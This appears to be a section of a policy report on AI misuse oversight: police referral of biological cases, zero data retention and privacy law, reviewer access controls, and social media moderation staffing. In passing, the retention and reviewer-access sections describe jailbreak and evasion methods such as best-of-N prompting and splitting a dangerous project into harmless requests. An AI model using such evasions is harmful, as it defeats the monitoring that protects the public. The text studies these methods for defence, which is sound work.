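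Police can establish who a reported user is, but they need scientists to judge the experiment. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. The list does not include chikungunya virus, the subject of the grant application Anthropic blocked in May 2026. Judging intent also takes evidence about the person's funding, publications and institution, as Gregory Koblentz said of Anthropic's cases. No single agency is likely to hold all of that evidence.

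The usual tests for a violent threat fit this case badly because the user has named no victim or date, and the experiments might take years. A company would struggle to call the risk imminent, and it might struggle to use the Stored Communications Act's exception for emergencies that require disclosure "without delay". It might rely on another exception, or argue that users consented to disclosure when they accepted its privacy policy. Lawyers should settle the legal basis for disclosure before the first case arrives. Otherwise, the company's stored records may expire before they agree.

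Reporting across the border raises another legal problem because the Act's emergency exception covers disclosures to US federal, state and local bodies. This may explain why OpenAI sent the Brazilian case to the FBI, which can pass information to foreign police through its offices in US embassies. Interpol also connects national police forces. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with Canadian police, so it presumably believes it has a legal basis for using them. Even then, Canadian police might wait for British police to check the laboratory, while British police wait for the Canadians to question the user. No public procedure sets out which country should lead when an AI company has found the case.

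No international inspectorate exists to take over these cases. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, has a small support unit in Geneva with no power to investigate. A member state can complain to the UN Security Council about a suspected violation, but a company cannot. The World Health Organization responds to outbreaks but has no authority to investigate someone's intentions.

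If the laboratory belonged to a state's military, telling the local police could alert the people running the project. In the chikungunya case, the company would do better to tell its own government, which could use intelligence, sanctions or diplomacy but could not search the institute. Anthropic did not name the government authorities it informed or say what they did.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a threshold for referring biological cases or a list of the agencies it would contact. They could settle both with those agencies before releasing a more capable model. OpenAI's promise to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police came 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

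## Zero data retention and privacy law

A company can investigate or refer a user only if it still has the conversation, and many business customers don't want it kept. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider stores no prompts or outputs after processing them. ZDR is for organisations such as banks, law firms and drug companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that it never applied to consumer ChatGPT.

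### One request, with and without retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) does not change how a request is sent, screened or answered. Suppose a scientist at a drug company asks the company's in-house assistant how a change to a viral protein would affect the virus. The assistant sends her question through the company's API account, usually with the earlier messages in the conversation. A live classifier scores the text, the model writes an answer, and another classifier may check the answer before she sees it.

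Zero data retention (ZDR) changes what OpenAI keeps after it answers a request. By default, OpenAI writes API prompts and answers to an abuse-monitoring log, along with metadata such as classifier outputs. It keeps the log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs the log to protect its services or other people. Under ZDR, it leaves the customer's content out of the log. Even then, OpenAI's machines may hold encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and they store a background job's response on disk for about ten minutes.

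A live classifier can therefore read everything the assistant sends and block the answer, but it can't compare the question with one the scientist asked last week in a separate conversation, or with one from a colleague.

OpenAI's terms exclude customer content from the log under ZDR, but they do not clearly exclude classifier outputs. OpenAI also keeps account details, billing information and usage statistics. A month later, an investigator might be able to see that the drug company sent 40 requests in one day and that three scored high for biology. The investigator could not find out which virus they concerned or whether the answers were useful. If staff discovered a new method of misuse, they could not search last month's conversations for earlier examples.

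### When another company stands in between

The provider in this example may know the drug company but not the scientist. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. This makes sense when the customer knows its users and wants to prevent misuse, but it fails when the customer hides its users, as the platform in the chikungunya case did.

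When a customer uses a model through a cloud service, a third company handles the data. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, required customers to choose a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use certain models, including Claude Fable 5. By choosing it, customers instructed AWS to retain data and share it with the model's developer. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an Anthropic help page, says that data retained through Amazon's Bedrock service stays in AWS, and that Google Cloud likewise keeps its customers' data. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic examines the data where it is stored, but a customer would need to ask who can open it.

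Outside tools create another gap. If the assistant sends the scientist's question to another company's database, that company's retention rules apply to the copy it receives, even if the model provider keeps nothing.

### What the companies keep

The consumer retention periods below, and all of Google's, come from terms the companies published in 2025. The other periods come from terms available in autumn 2026.

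| Provider | Consumer chats | Business API | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days by default | For approved customers |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | At least 30 days by default for the most capable models; contract terms for others | For eligible customers, with limits on the most capable models |
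| Google | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | 55 days on the Gemini API | On Google Cloud, with approval and changed settings |

Providers can keep flagged content much longer. Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, and classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review even under zero data retention, because it has to report such material.

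The companies also differ in who can read what they keep. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read conversations retained under the rule for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. OpenAI shares flagged content with an outside company's review platform, which keeps samples only during the review. Google's consumer terms allowed human reviewers to read some chats to improve its products, and let Google keep those chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account.

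A deletion period also sets a deadline for reviewers. In the earlier backlog example, a new case waited about 17 days. If the company saved only the flagged message and deleted everything else after 30 days, the reviewer would find 13 days of history from before the flag, and none after a month's wait. The company could save the surrounding conversations as soon as a flag arrives, but most flags for rare harms are wrong, so it would mostly be saving innocent people's conversations.

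### Restricting ZDR for the most capable models

Anthropic has restricted zero data retention for its most capable models. On 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists versions 5.1 and 5.2. The company applies the rule when a model's abilities are a substantial step up and create elevated risk if misused. A capability threshold can therefore change what data investigators have, as well as what the model refuses. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the company did not impose the rule on its latest Opus model.

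Some large customers objected. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Palantir pressed Anthropic for irrevocable ZDR guarantees and Nvidia limited Claude to less sensitive work. Booz Allen barred its employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

On 19 August, OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's announcement probably did not prompt the work, though it may have sped it up. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. The EFS public beta opened on 23 November.

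OpenAI also places conditions on ZDR. It can withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers if it warns them in writing. It can also keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, where it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### What EU and US law require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, which includes prompts linked to an identifiable person. Companies usually cite their "legitimate interests" as the basis for abuse monitoring. They have to identify the interest, show that the monitoring is necessary, and weigh the interest against users' rights. Preventing fraud and securing networks are recognised interests, but necessity is harder to show, because a company should use a less intrusive method if one would work as well. Once customer-held monitoring works reliably,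 a provider may find it harder to justify holding the logs itself.

The regulation sets no fixed storage period, so a company has to explain why it needs the period it chose, whether that is 30 days or two years. It can't collect logs to find abuse and then freely reuse them for an incompatible purpose, such as advertising.

Under the GDPR, legitimate interests alone do not justify processing sensitive data about health, religion, politics or sex life. A company also needs a justification such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. People tell chatbots about all of these subjects, and a classifier has to process a message to determine what it contains. It is not obvious which justification covers scanning every conversation. The GDPR also restricts data about criminal offences, which could affect a company that keeps files on suspected attackers.

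People in the EU generally have a right not to face a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human review and contest the result. Losing a chatbot account might be significant enough if a business depends on it, but may not be if it was only used for recipes.

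Adding a person to approve each ban doesn't necessarily solve this. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. That year, the EU's highest court also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A reviewer who approves hundreds of classifier scores a day might not satisfy the law, so a company that expands enforcement in Europe needs reviewers with enough time to reach their own conclusions.

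EU law also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. The drug company would normally be the controller and the AI provider its processor. But a provider that scans conversations to enforce its own rules is arguably acting for its own purposes. That could make it a controller too, with separate duties to the scientist, who may never have seen the provider's terms.

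Sending logs from Europe to reviewers in the US requires a legal transfer mechanism, such as standard contractual clauses or the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. OpenAI lets approved customers store content in Europe, but account data and other metadata may leave the region. If that metadata identifies a person, the transfer rules still apply.

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, though federal laws protect medical and financial records. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers, for instance by promising ZDR and secretly keeping their prompts. California requires larger companies to disclose how long they keep personal data, or how they decide, and to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. These companies can refuse a deletion request when they need the data for security. California's new rules on automated decisions cover areas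 such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, so they would rarely apply to a chatbot ban.

### The New York Times case

A court can override a company's normal deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

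The order required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, including those it had promised to remove within 30 days. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without ZDR, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations.

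None of those users had to be suspected of misuse. A provider that keeps logs to catch attackers also creates records that litigants and police can seek, as the earlier figures on government requests show. ZDR protects users better than a promise to delete because the provider has no stored conversations to hand over. Customer-held logs give less protection because a court can order the customer to produce them.

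### Does access to frontier biology need retention?

Anthropic argues that it needs retained data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

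The argument makes sense, but a provider could detect some of these patterns without keeping any text. Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 1 in 50 of an ordinary biologist's requests and 1 in 4 of an attacker's. After 200 requests, the biologist has 4 high scores and the attacker has 50, so the provider can tell them apart from the scores alone. But a virologist who studies transmissibility might also have 50, and someone would have to read the requests to tell her from the attacker. A provider therefore needs retained text more for judging whether suspicious requests are malicious than for detecting them.

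There is little public evidence that the 30-day rule catches biological misuse. Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved Fable or Mythos models, and that case was illicit distillation. This isn't evidence that the rule failed, because the report covers less than three months in which the rule was in effect, and the models' other safeguards may have deterred or stopped attackers.

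Anthropic's exception also weakens a strict version of its claim. The company offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable, accepting that some of them could use a highly capable model without stored conversations. That is reasonable for an established company with its own security staff, but it would be riskier for an unknown customer asking about viruses. Someone who stole an established company's API key could also use the model without having their conversations stored.

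Commercial interest doesn't explain the original rule well. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also recognised that the rule could harm its business if competitors did not follow.

Customers have good reasons to object, though. A drug company's prompts may describe an unpatented compound, and a law firm may have no right to let an outsider read a client's documents. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Global Security Mag that logging is a fundamental part of security and that customers with extremely sensitive data can run open-weight models themselves. That would protect the data, but no provider could monitor the work. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*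 that more companies are looking at open models.

### Alternatives to full retention

Suppose someone spends 90 days on a dangerous biology project, sending ten related requests a day, and a classifier first flags him on day 60.

With 30 days of encrypted storage, software could examine the previous 300 requests, but not the 300 before those. OpenAI's version bars people from reviewing the stored content unless the law requires it. This protects customers from curious or dishonest employees, but it also prevents staff from checking whether the software misclassified a request.

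If the provider keeps content only after a request is flagged, it has the request from day 60 but almost none of the 600 that led up to it. This stores much less about innocent users, but an attacker who splits the project into harmless pieces may never trigger a flag.

Customer-run monitoring keeps the history in the customer's own storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one such system, Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can still take enforcement action, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversation.

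Anthropic's EFS works similarly. According to Metz, the customer holds the encryption keys, and the cloud service runs Anthropic software that performs occasional 15-minute scans. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the resulting alerts, called Safety Cases, list the type of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back.

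That review may be difficult. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the protected safety records, and that the alerts omit the original prompts and answers. The customer would therefore probably need logs from its own application. On Anthropic's platform, EFS covers requests through the main Messages API but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions with managed agents.

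Customer-run monitoring is least effective when the customer is the attacker, because an alert warns him that his activity has been flagged. Anthropic also receives an alert and could ban him, but it would have to decide without reading the conversation. Its investigators also could not compare the text of similar projects at ten different companies, which might otherwise help them recognise one person using ten accounts.

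Under this arrangement, a regulated firm also has to staff the alert queue itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Suppose 1,000 customers receive a total of 2,000 alerts a week, and each alert takes 15 minutes. A central team of 21 could handle them all, at the working hours and pace used earlier. Divided among the customers, the work is only half an hour a week each, but every customer needs someone who can recognise a cyberattack or a dangerous biology experiment. A large bank has security staff who can recognise a cyberattack, but it probably doesn't employ a virologist.

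## Limiting reviewers' access to hazardous material

A company that keeps conversations to investigate misuse has to decide which staff can read them. Reviewers may see dangerous technical material, details of users' private lives, and exactly where the company's detection fails.

Dangerous technical material is an information hazard, meaning that true information could cause harm if it spreads. The most hazardous cases are usually those in which the safeguards failed and the model answered, because a blocked request contains only what the user wrote. A case file can also be more dangerous than the separate messages. An attacker may split a project into harmless questions asked over several weeks, and a good investigator puts them together on one page. For the same reason, US classification rules let an agency classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something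 new.

Knowledge of the detection system is harder to contain, because a reviewer can remember it. By seeing which messages the classifier flagged and which it missed, a reviewer learns how to word a request to get past it. A reseller relay might pay more for that knowledge than for any single conversation.

### Accidents, theft, pressure and distress

Reviewers can spread hazardous material by accident. A reviewer might paste a passage into a team chat to get a colleague's opinion, and the chat system could then store it for years where dozens of people can find it. Unlike background checks, a review tool that blocks copying prevents this.

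Deliberate theft means that a reviewer takes material to sell or use. An honest reviewer could also be coerced into stealing, for example by a foreign government that threatens their relatives. It helps if reviewers can't open files alone, because they can then truthfully say that they are unable to comply.

Reviewers can also suffer psychological harm from reading about child abuse, planned killings and suicide. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. People who review AI conversations probably see more text and fewer images than social media moderators, but their own decisions can also distress them, for example if they dismiss a threat and later learn that the user carried it out.

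Confidentiality rules add to the strain on reviewers if they prevent them from talking about their work, so a company should provide counsellors who are allowed to hear about cases. It can also limit the hours each person spends on the worst material. If ten reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on such material, a 20-hour limit means the company needs 15 reviewers to do the same work. Five more people then see the material, so a limit meant to protect staff can increase the risk of a leak.

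### The Twitter precedent

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2025), which contains the federal appeals court's opinion in his case, describes how he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman, in June 2014. That December, Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, and they discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo then repeatedly opened the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Binasaker later sent him three $100,000 payments, two of them after Abouammo had left Twitter.

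In 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. He received 42 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court overturned only the record-falsification conviction, because prosecutors had tried that charge in the wrong state. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on the user data, but did find "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence" that he had.

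A second employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement, FBI agent Wu (2019) alleges that Alzabarah opened the data of far more users, over 6,000 between May and November 2015, including about 5,726 in June. He fled to Saudi Arabia after Twitter questioned him, and no court has tried him.

Wu also describes a day in May when Alzabarah accessed two accounts around the time of several phone calls with a Saudi official. Later that day, Saudi Arabia submitted emergency requests for data on both accounts, and Twitter granted them. A company that receives such a request should probably check whether one of its own employees has recently accessed the account.

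Neither man's job required access to private user data. According to Wu, Twitter has since restricted this access to staff whose duties require it. That rule would have stopped both men, but it would not stop a corrupt reviewer at an AI company, whose job is to read users' conversations.

Their patterns of access also call for different controls. Alzabarah accessed about 190 accounts a day in June, which should have triggered even a crude alarm for unusual volume. Abouammo would not have triggered one, since the complaint lists only seven days on which he opened the main critic's account. A tool that required an assigned case number would have blocked both men, as long as they couldn't create cases themselves.

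AI companies' users face the same potential harm. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that her brother had been detained and tortured in Saudi Arabia over a satirical Twitter account and had since disappeared. The court did not identify who had exposed him in its summary of the facts. AI conversations could reveal much more than an email address, including a dissident's plans, sources and fears.

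The Saudi official wanted to identify critics, so the case is weaker evidence about the theft of technical material. It doesn't show whether anyone would bribe a reviewer for a dangerous biology protocol, and it can't show how common insider abuse is.

### Limiting what each reviewer can open

Microsoft describes its case-by-case access in unusual detail. On its Azure AI service, human reviewers can read content only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They retrieve it by individual request ID, which makes it hard to browse a customer's history out of curiosity but also slows account-level review. An investigator who needs 300 requests may have to justify and retrieve each one separately.

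Redaction removes details that a reviewer doesn't need. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that when users share chats for model training, the company separates the chats from the user's identity before anyone reviews them and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. An enforcement team could do the same for a first review, replacing technical steps with a general description. This reduces accidental spread or theft of hazardous details and distress to reviewers. But the missing detail may be the one that distinguishes vaccine research from weapons work, in which case a second person has to review the case.

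Separate queues for biological and cyber material keep a dishonest reviewer from seeing both, but they make staffing less flexible. Suppose 12 generalists can each clear 120 cases a week and the company divides them equally between the queues. If 900 cyber cases and 400 biology cases arrive in a week, the cyber backlog grows by 180 while the biology team has room for 320 more. A combined team could clear all 1,300. Separating specialists reduces flexibility less because few people can judge both subjects.

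Regional limits divide the staff further. Microsoft uses reviewers in the European Economic Area for models deployed there. If each round-the-clock seat takes six people, separate biology and cyber queues in two regions would require 24 people just to keep one on duty in each queue.

Some approved Azure customers can opt out of human review. This prevents reviewers from leaking these customers' conversations, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

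### Vetting people and watching access

Vetting means checking a person's background before giving them access. It can identify someone who lied about past employment, has a relevant conviction or has an obvious conflict of interest. It also delays hiring, so the company may lose good candidates. Vetting can't predict whom someone will meet later. Twitter hired Abouammo seven months before he met Binasaker. Excluding foreigners would not have kept Abouammo out either, because he was a US citizen, and it could exclude reviewers who understand Arabic, Russian or Chinese.

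Temporary access prevents people from keeping permissions they no longer need. Alzabarah may have kept an old, "grandfathered" permission to use Profile Viewer. If so, automatic expiry would have removed it, but expiry would also interrupt long investigations whenever staff had to renew their access.

Logs help investigators reconstruct who opened what, and they deter people who expect someone to check. Anthropic's reviewers cannot alter the log of their access to retained data, and Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their data. But Twitter's logs recorded Abouammo's searches and did not prevent them. Someone independent of the review team has to examine unusual access, which takes staff time even when nothing is wrong.

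With two-person approval, a reviewer can't open sensitive material until a colleague agrees. This makes theft by one person harder and gives a coerced employee a reason to refuse. But it doesn't stop two people working together, and a manager who approves 100 requests a day may stop reading them. A request made at 11 p.m. could also wait nine hours for a manager who starts at 8 a.m. If there is an imminent threat to life, a reviewer should be able to open the file immediately, and the system should automatically alert a second person to check the reason afterwards.

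Secure workstations are locked-down computers for sensitive work. Microsoft requires its reviewers to use them and to get a manager's approval for access. A workstation that blocks downloads, personal email and copying prevents many accidental leaks and makes theft harder, though a reviewer can still photograph the screen. These restrictions can slow a specialist who needs outside software to judge a file, and an on-call reviewer without a secure workstation at home may have to travel to the office.

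Contractors need the same controls as employees, plus a contract that specifies who investigates a leak and when access ends. An OpenAI document archived by ConductAtlas allows authorised employees and specialised contractors to access stored API business data. OpenAI's rules for suppliers require formal approval for access to systems that store its data, and access audits at least every quarter. If a contractor changes projects just after an audit and nobody removes their access, they could keep it for almost three months. Restricting contractors to spam and other low-risk cases avoids much of this danger, but they can't then help with a surge in biology cases.

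### OpenAI's rules and official practice

The rules for reviewers in OpenAI's April post, such as limited access and confidentiality, resemble parts of the US government's rules for classified information. Before seeing such information, a government employee must generally pass a background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know that particular information. Access to some top-secret encryption keys requires two authorised people to be present.

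OpenAI's post does not mention background checks, two-person approval or special rules for biological material. The company may use all of them, since a public post about violence is unlikely to list every internal control. But outsiders can't compare its vetting with the government's.

In US laboratories, people must pass an FBI security risk assessment before they can access certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous ones must also assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them. These rules mainly control access to physical materials, so a reviewer at an AI company can read a detailed plan for an experiment with one of these pathogens without the official check that a technician would need to handle it.

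An AI company can't copy the government system directly. It usually can't get security clearances for its staff without government sponsorship, so it has to rely on private checks. Governments also label much of their sensitive information before sharing it, but an AI company's users send material without labels, so a person or an automated system has to examine it before the company knows who should be allowed to read it.

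### A biological case in two stages

Suppose a classifier flags six requests about changing a property of a virus. Software gives the account a case number and prepares a summary that omits the user's name, the virus's name and any laboratory steps. The summary records that the model refused four requests and answered two, that the user claims to work at a university, and that the account has no earlier violations.

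The first reviewer can dismiss the case, restrict the account or escalate the case to a specialist. Because the model answered two requests, she restricts the account's access to biology help and escalates the case. She can make this decision without knowing how the experiment works.

A vetted biologist reads a more detailed summary. It still doesn't show whether the answers would help someone make a dangerous change, so he asks for the full text of those two exchanges. A manager approves access for four hours, and he reads them on a secure workstation. If they contain only general textbook material, he can recommend lifting the restriction. If they would provide serious help, he records that conclusion without copying the steps into the case file.

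An investigator may then need the user's name, employer and linked accounts, but not the experimental details. The biologist can answer specific questions about the science without learning who the user is. This split makes it harder for either employee to leak the whole case, but it takes longer than letting one expert read everything, and the investigator may miss a connection that depends on a technical detail.

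The first reviewer can also make mistakes because the summary leaves out relevant details. Suppose reviewers dismiss 170 biology cases a week and are wrong about 2% of them, or about three a week. A specialist who checks a random 5% of the dismissals will find a mistake about once every six weeks. It would make sense to check a larger share of the cases in which the model answered, even though the specialist would have to read more hazardous material.

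## How social media companies expanded their safety staff

Splitting cases among several reviewers takes more people. Social media companies have hired thousands of safety staff, and three of their expansions show how fast companies can do this and what it costs. Their staffing figures are not all comparable, because some cover only content reviewers, who decide whether a post breaks the rules, while others cover everyone who works on safety and security.

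### Facebook after 2017

In April 2017, a man in Thailand killed his daughter on Facebook's live video service. The footage stayed up for about a day and drew 370,000 views. Fortune's *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017) reported on 3 May that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would add 3,000 people over the next year to the 4,500 already reviewing posts.

Facebook expected to have all 7,500 reviewers by the end of December, about four months early, according to Manila Bulletin's *The worst job in tech* (2018). The company separately planned to double its safety and security employees and contractors to 20,000 by the end of 2018. In July 2018, Silver's *Hard Questions* (2018) counted the 7,500 reviewers as part of that larger group. A 4 December update to her post put the group at over 30,000, about half of them reviewers.

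Facebook went from 4,500 reviewers to about 15,000 in 19 months, but it is unclear when most of them joined. Either the number doubled between July and December 2018, or the July figure was out of date. Osofsky (2019) wrote in *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* that the review team had more than doubled in each of the past two years. Starting from 4,500, that growth would give more than 18,000 reviewers, so he may have been counting a different group.

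Most of Facebook's reviewers worked for outside firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and Genpact. The company would not give the exact share to Barrett (2020) for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, an independent study from New York University. Barrett put the total number of reviewers at 15,000 in June 2020, so the rapid growth had stopped by then.

### YouTube's target of 10,000

YouTube announced its expansion in December 2017. In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, chief executive Susan Wojcicki wrote that some people were exploiting the site to mislead, harass or harm others. The company had spent the year working on violent extremism and now wanted to apply the same methods to child safety and hate speech. It also wanted to reassure advertisers, who did not want their brands next to harmful videos.

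She set a goal of more than 10,000 people in 2018, counting everyone across Google who worked on content that might break its rules. She did not say how many were contractors, and she gave no starting number, so outsiders can't work out how fast Google hired. In May 2018, Los Angeles Times' *YouTube says it's working to be a safer place for advertisers* (2018) quoted her describing the 10,000 as a commitment for the end of the year. Barrett counted about 10,000 people in June 2020, most of them apparently contractors, so Google had roughly reached the goal by then.

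YouTube also planned to rely more on software than on hiring. Wojcicki estimated that since June 2017, its software had scanned and flagged extremist material that would have occupied 180,000 people working 40 hours a week, 18 times the staff she was aiming for. People had helped train the software by reviewing nearly two million videos.

### Burmese-language reviewers

Facebook hired Burmese speakers long after people had warned it about hate speech in Myanmar. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) reports that Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and that a second started in early 2015. Reviewers in Manila handled posts from Myanmar in English and left the ones they couldn't read to Facebook.

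Barrett writes that Facebook still had no more than a few Burmese-speaking reviewers when the army and allied groups drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of Myanmar. As many as 10,000 died. In March 2018, UN investigators said Facebook had played a "determining role". The next month, Zuckerberg told US senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers.

By June 2018, about 60 people were reviewing Facebook posts from Myanmar. Stecklow found that Facebook relied mainly on an Accenture operation in Kuala Lumpur and had no employees in Myanmar. NDTV's *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar* reports a target of at least 100 language experts by the end of the year. Facebook had 99 in November, according to Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, but Facebook did not publish how many were its own employees. Facebook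 had 18 million users in Myanmar, so there was one reviewer for about every 180,000 users, close to the worldwide ratio of one to 160,000 that Barrett gives for 2020.

| Group | Earlier count | Later count | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook content reviewers | 4,500 (May 2017) | About 15,000 (December 2018) | About 550 |
| Google staff working on harmful content | Not published | About 10,000 (June 2020) | Unknown |
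| Facebook's Burmese-language reviewers | About 60 (June 2018) | 99 (November 2018) | About 8 |

Facebook found most of the Burmese speakers it wanted within months of committing to hire them, but it had lost far more time before that decision. Stecklow describes a meeting at which about a dozen Facebook staff heard a clear warning in person and others listened by video. The company later admitted responding too slowly. An AI developer could likewise be a year late if it delays the decision to hire, even with a vendor ready to supply people in eight weeks.

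The new reviewers also needed software that could process Burmese posts. Facebook's systems had trouble processing the way many computers in Myanmar displayed Burmese script, so the company had to convert the text to a standard format before it could detect hate speech reliably. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in an earlier quarter. These figures don't measure how much hate speech it missed. Global Witness' *New investigation shows Facebook approves ads containing hate speech inciting genocide* (March 2022) found that the company still approved test advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya.

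### Why they could hire so quickly

The outsourcing firms already had offices, recruiters and managers. Osofsky notes that Accenture employed more than 450,000 people in over 200 cities and Cognizant more than 280,000, so a few thousand reviewers were a small addition for either. The firms could also move reviewers to new problems, as they did when political turmoil in Hong Kong and Iran led to more reports of hate speech and misinformation there.

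Facebook had also made the work easier to teach. Dave Willner joined a team of 12 moderators in the company's early years, when it had about 100 million users and a single page of rules. He replaced the page with a 15,000-word document that people without legal training could apply consistently. Policy staff later wrote very specific rules to leave moderators as little discretion as possible.

According to Silver, new reviewers had at least 80 hours with a live instructor, then practised on a copy of the real system. Christopher Gray, who joined the contractor CPL in Dublin in 2017, remembered his training as eight days of cursory slide presentations. He then sorted pornography by choosing "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", and CPL expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item. Reviewers anywhere in the world can recognise nudity, so Facebook could send reports of it to whoever was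 free.

Facebook could easily afford its reviewers. Clifford Jeudy, a moderator in Tampa, earned about $16 an hour. At that rate, all 15,000 reviewers working 2,000 hours a year would have earned $480 million, or about 2.6% of Facebook's $18.5 billion profit in 2019. The vendors' fees were presumably higher than the wages, but many reviewers earned far less than Jeudy, including some in Hyderabad who started at about $3,300 a year.

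### What fast growth cost

In November 2018, Zuckerberg conceded that moderators made the wrong decision in more than 10% of cases. By 2020, users and software were flagging over three million items a day, so Barrett estimates that moderators made about 300,000 mistakes daily. Facebook's own checks were not very reliable either. Vendors scored each moderator against an auditor's decisions, with a target of 98%, but Jeudy, a moderator, estimates that he got two-thirds of his recorded errors overturned. He and the auditors often interpreted the same rules differently.

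Valera Zaicev's experience suggests that speed and supervision both affected quality. He reviewed Russian-language posts in Dublin, at first in Facebook's own building. There he had 60 to 80 cases a day and could ask the company's regional experts for help. After his employer moved him to its own offices, the target rose to 350 a day, which cut the time per case in an eight-hour shift from about seven minutes to less than a minute and a half. His new supervisors did not know the region's slurs or terrorist groups, and he says the quality of decisions fell. Facebook denies that its contractors enforced quotas.

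Language coverage remained thin outside the largest markets. By 2020, Facebook's moderators understood more than 50 languages between them, but the service supported over 100. For other languages, they used translation software, which may miss a local insult or a threat that depends on local politics.

The work also made some moderators ill. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes a trainee in Phoenix who had to review a video of a killing in front of her class, then left the room crying so hard that she had trouble breathing. Gray and another Dublin moderator say doctors diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder. Accenture later asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the work could cause the disorder. Former moderators say on-site counselling was often just yoga and breathing exercises, though the vendors say they offered professional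 support.

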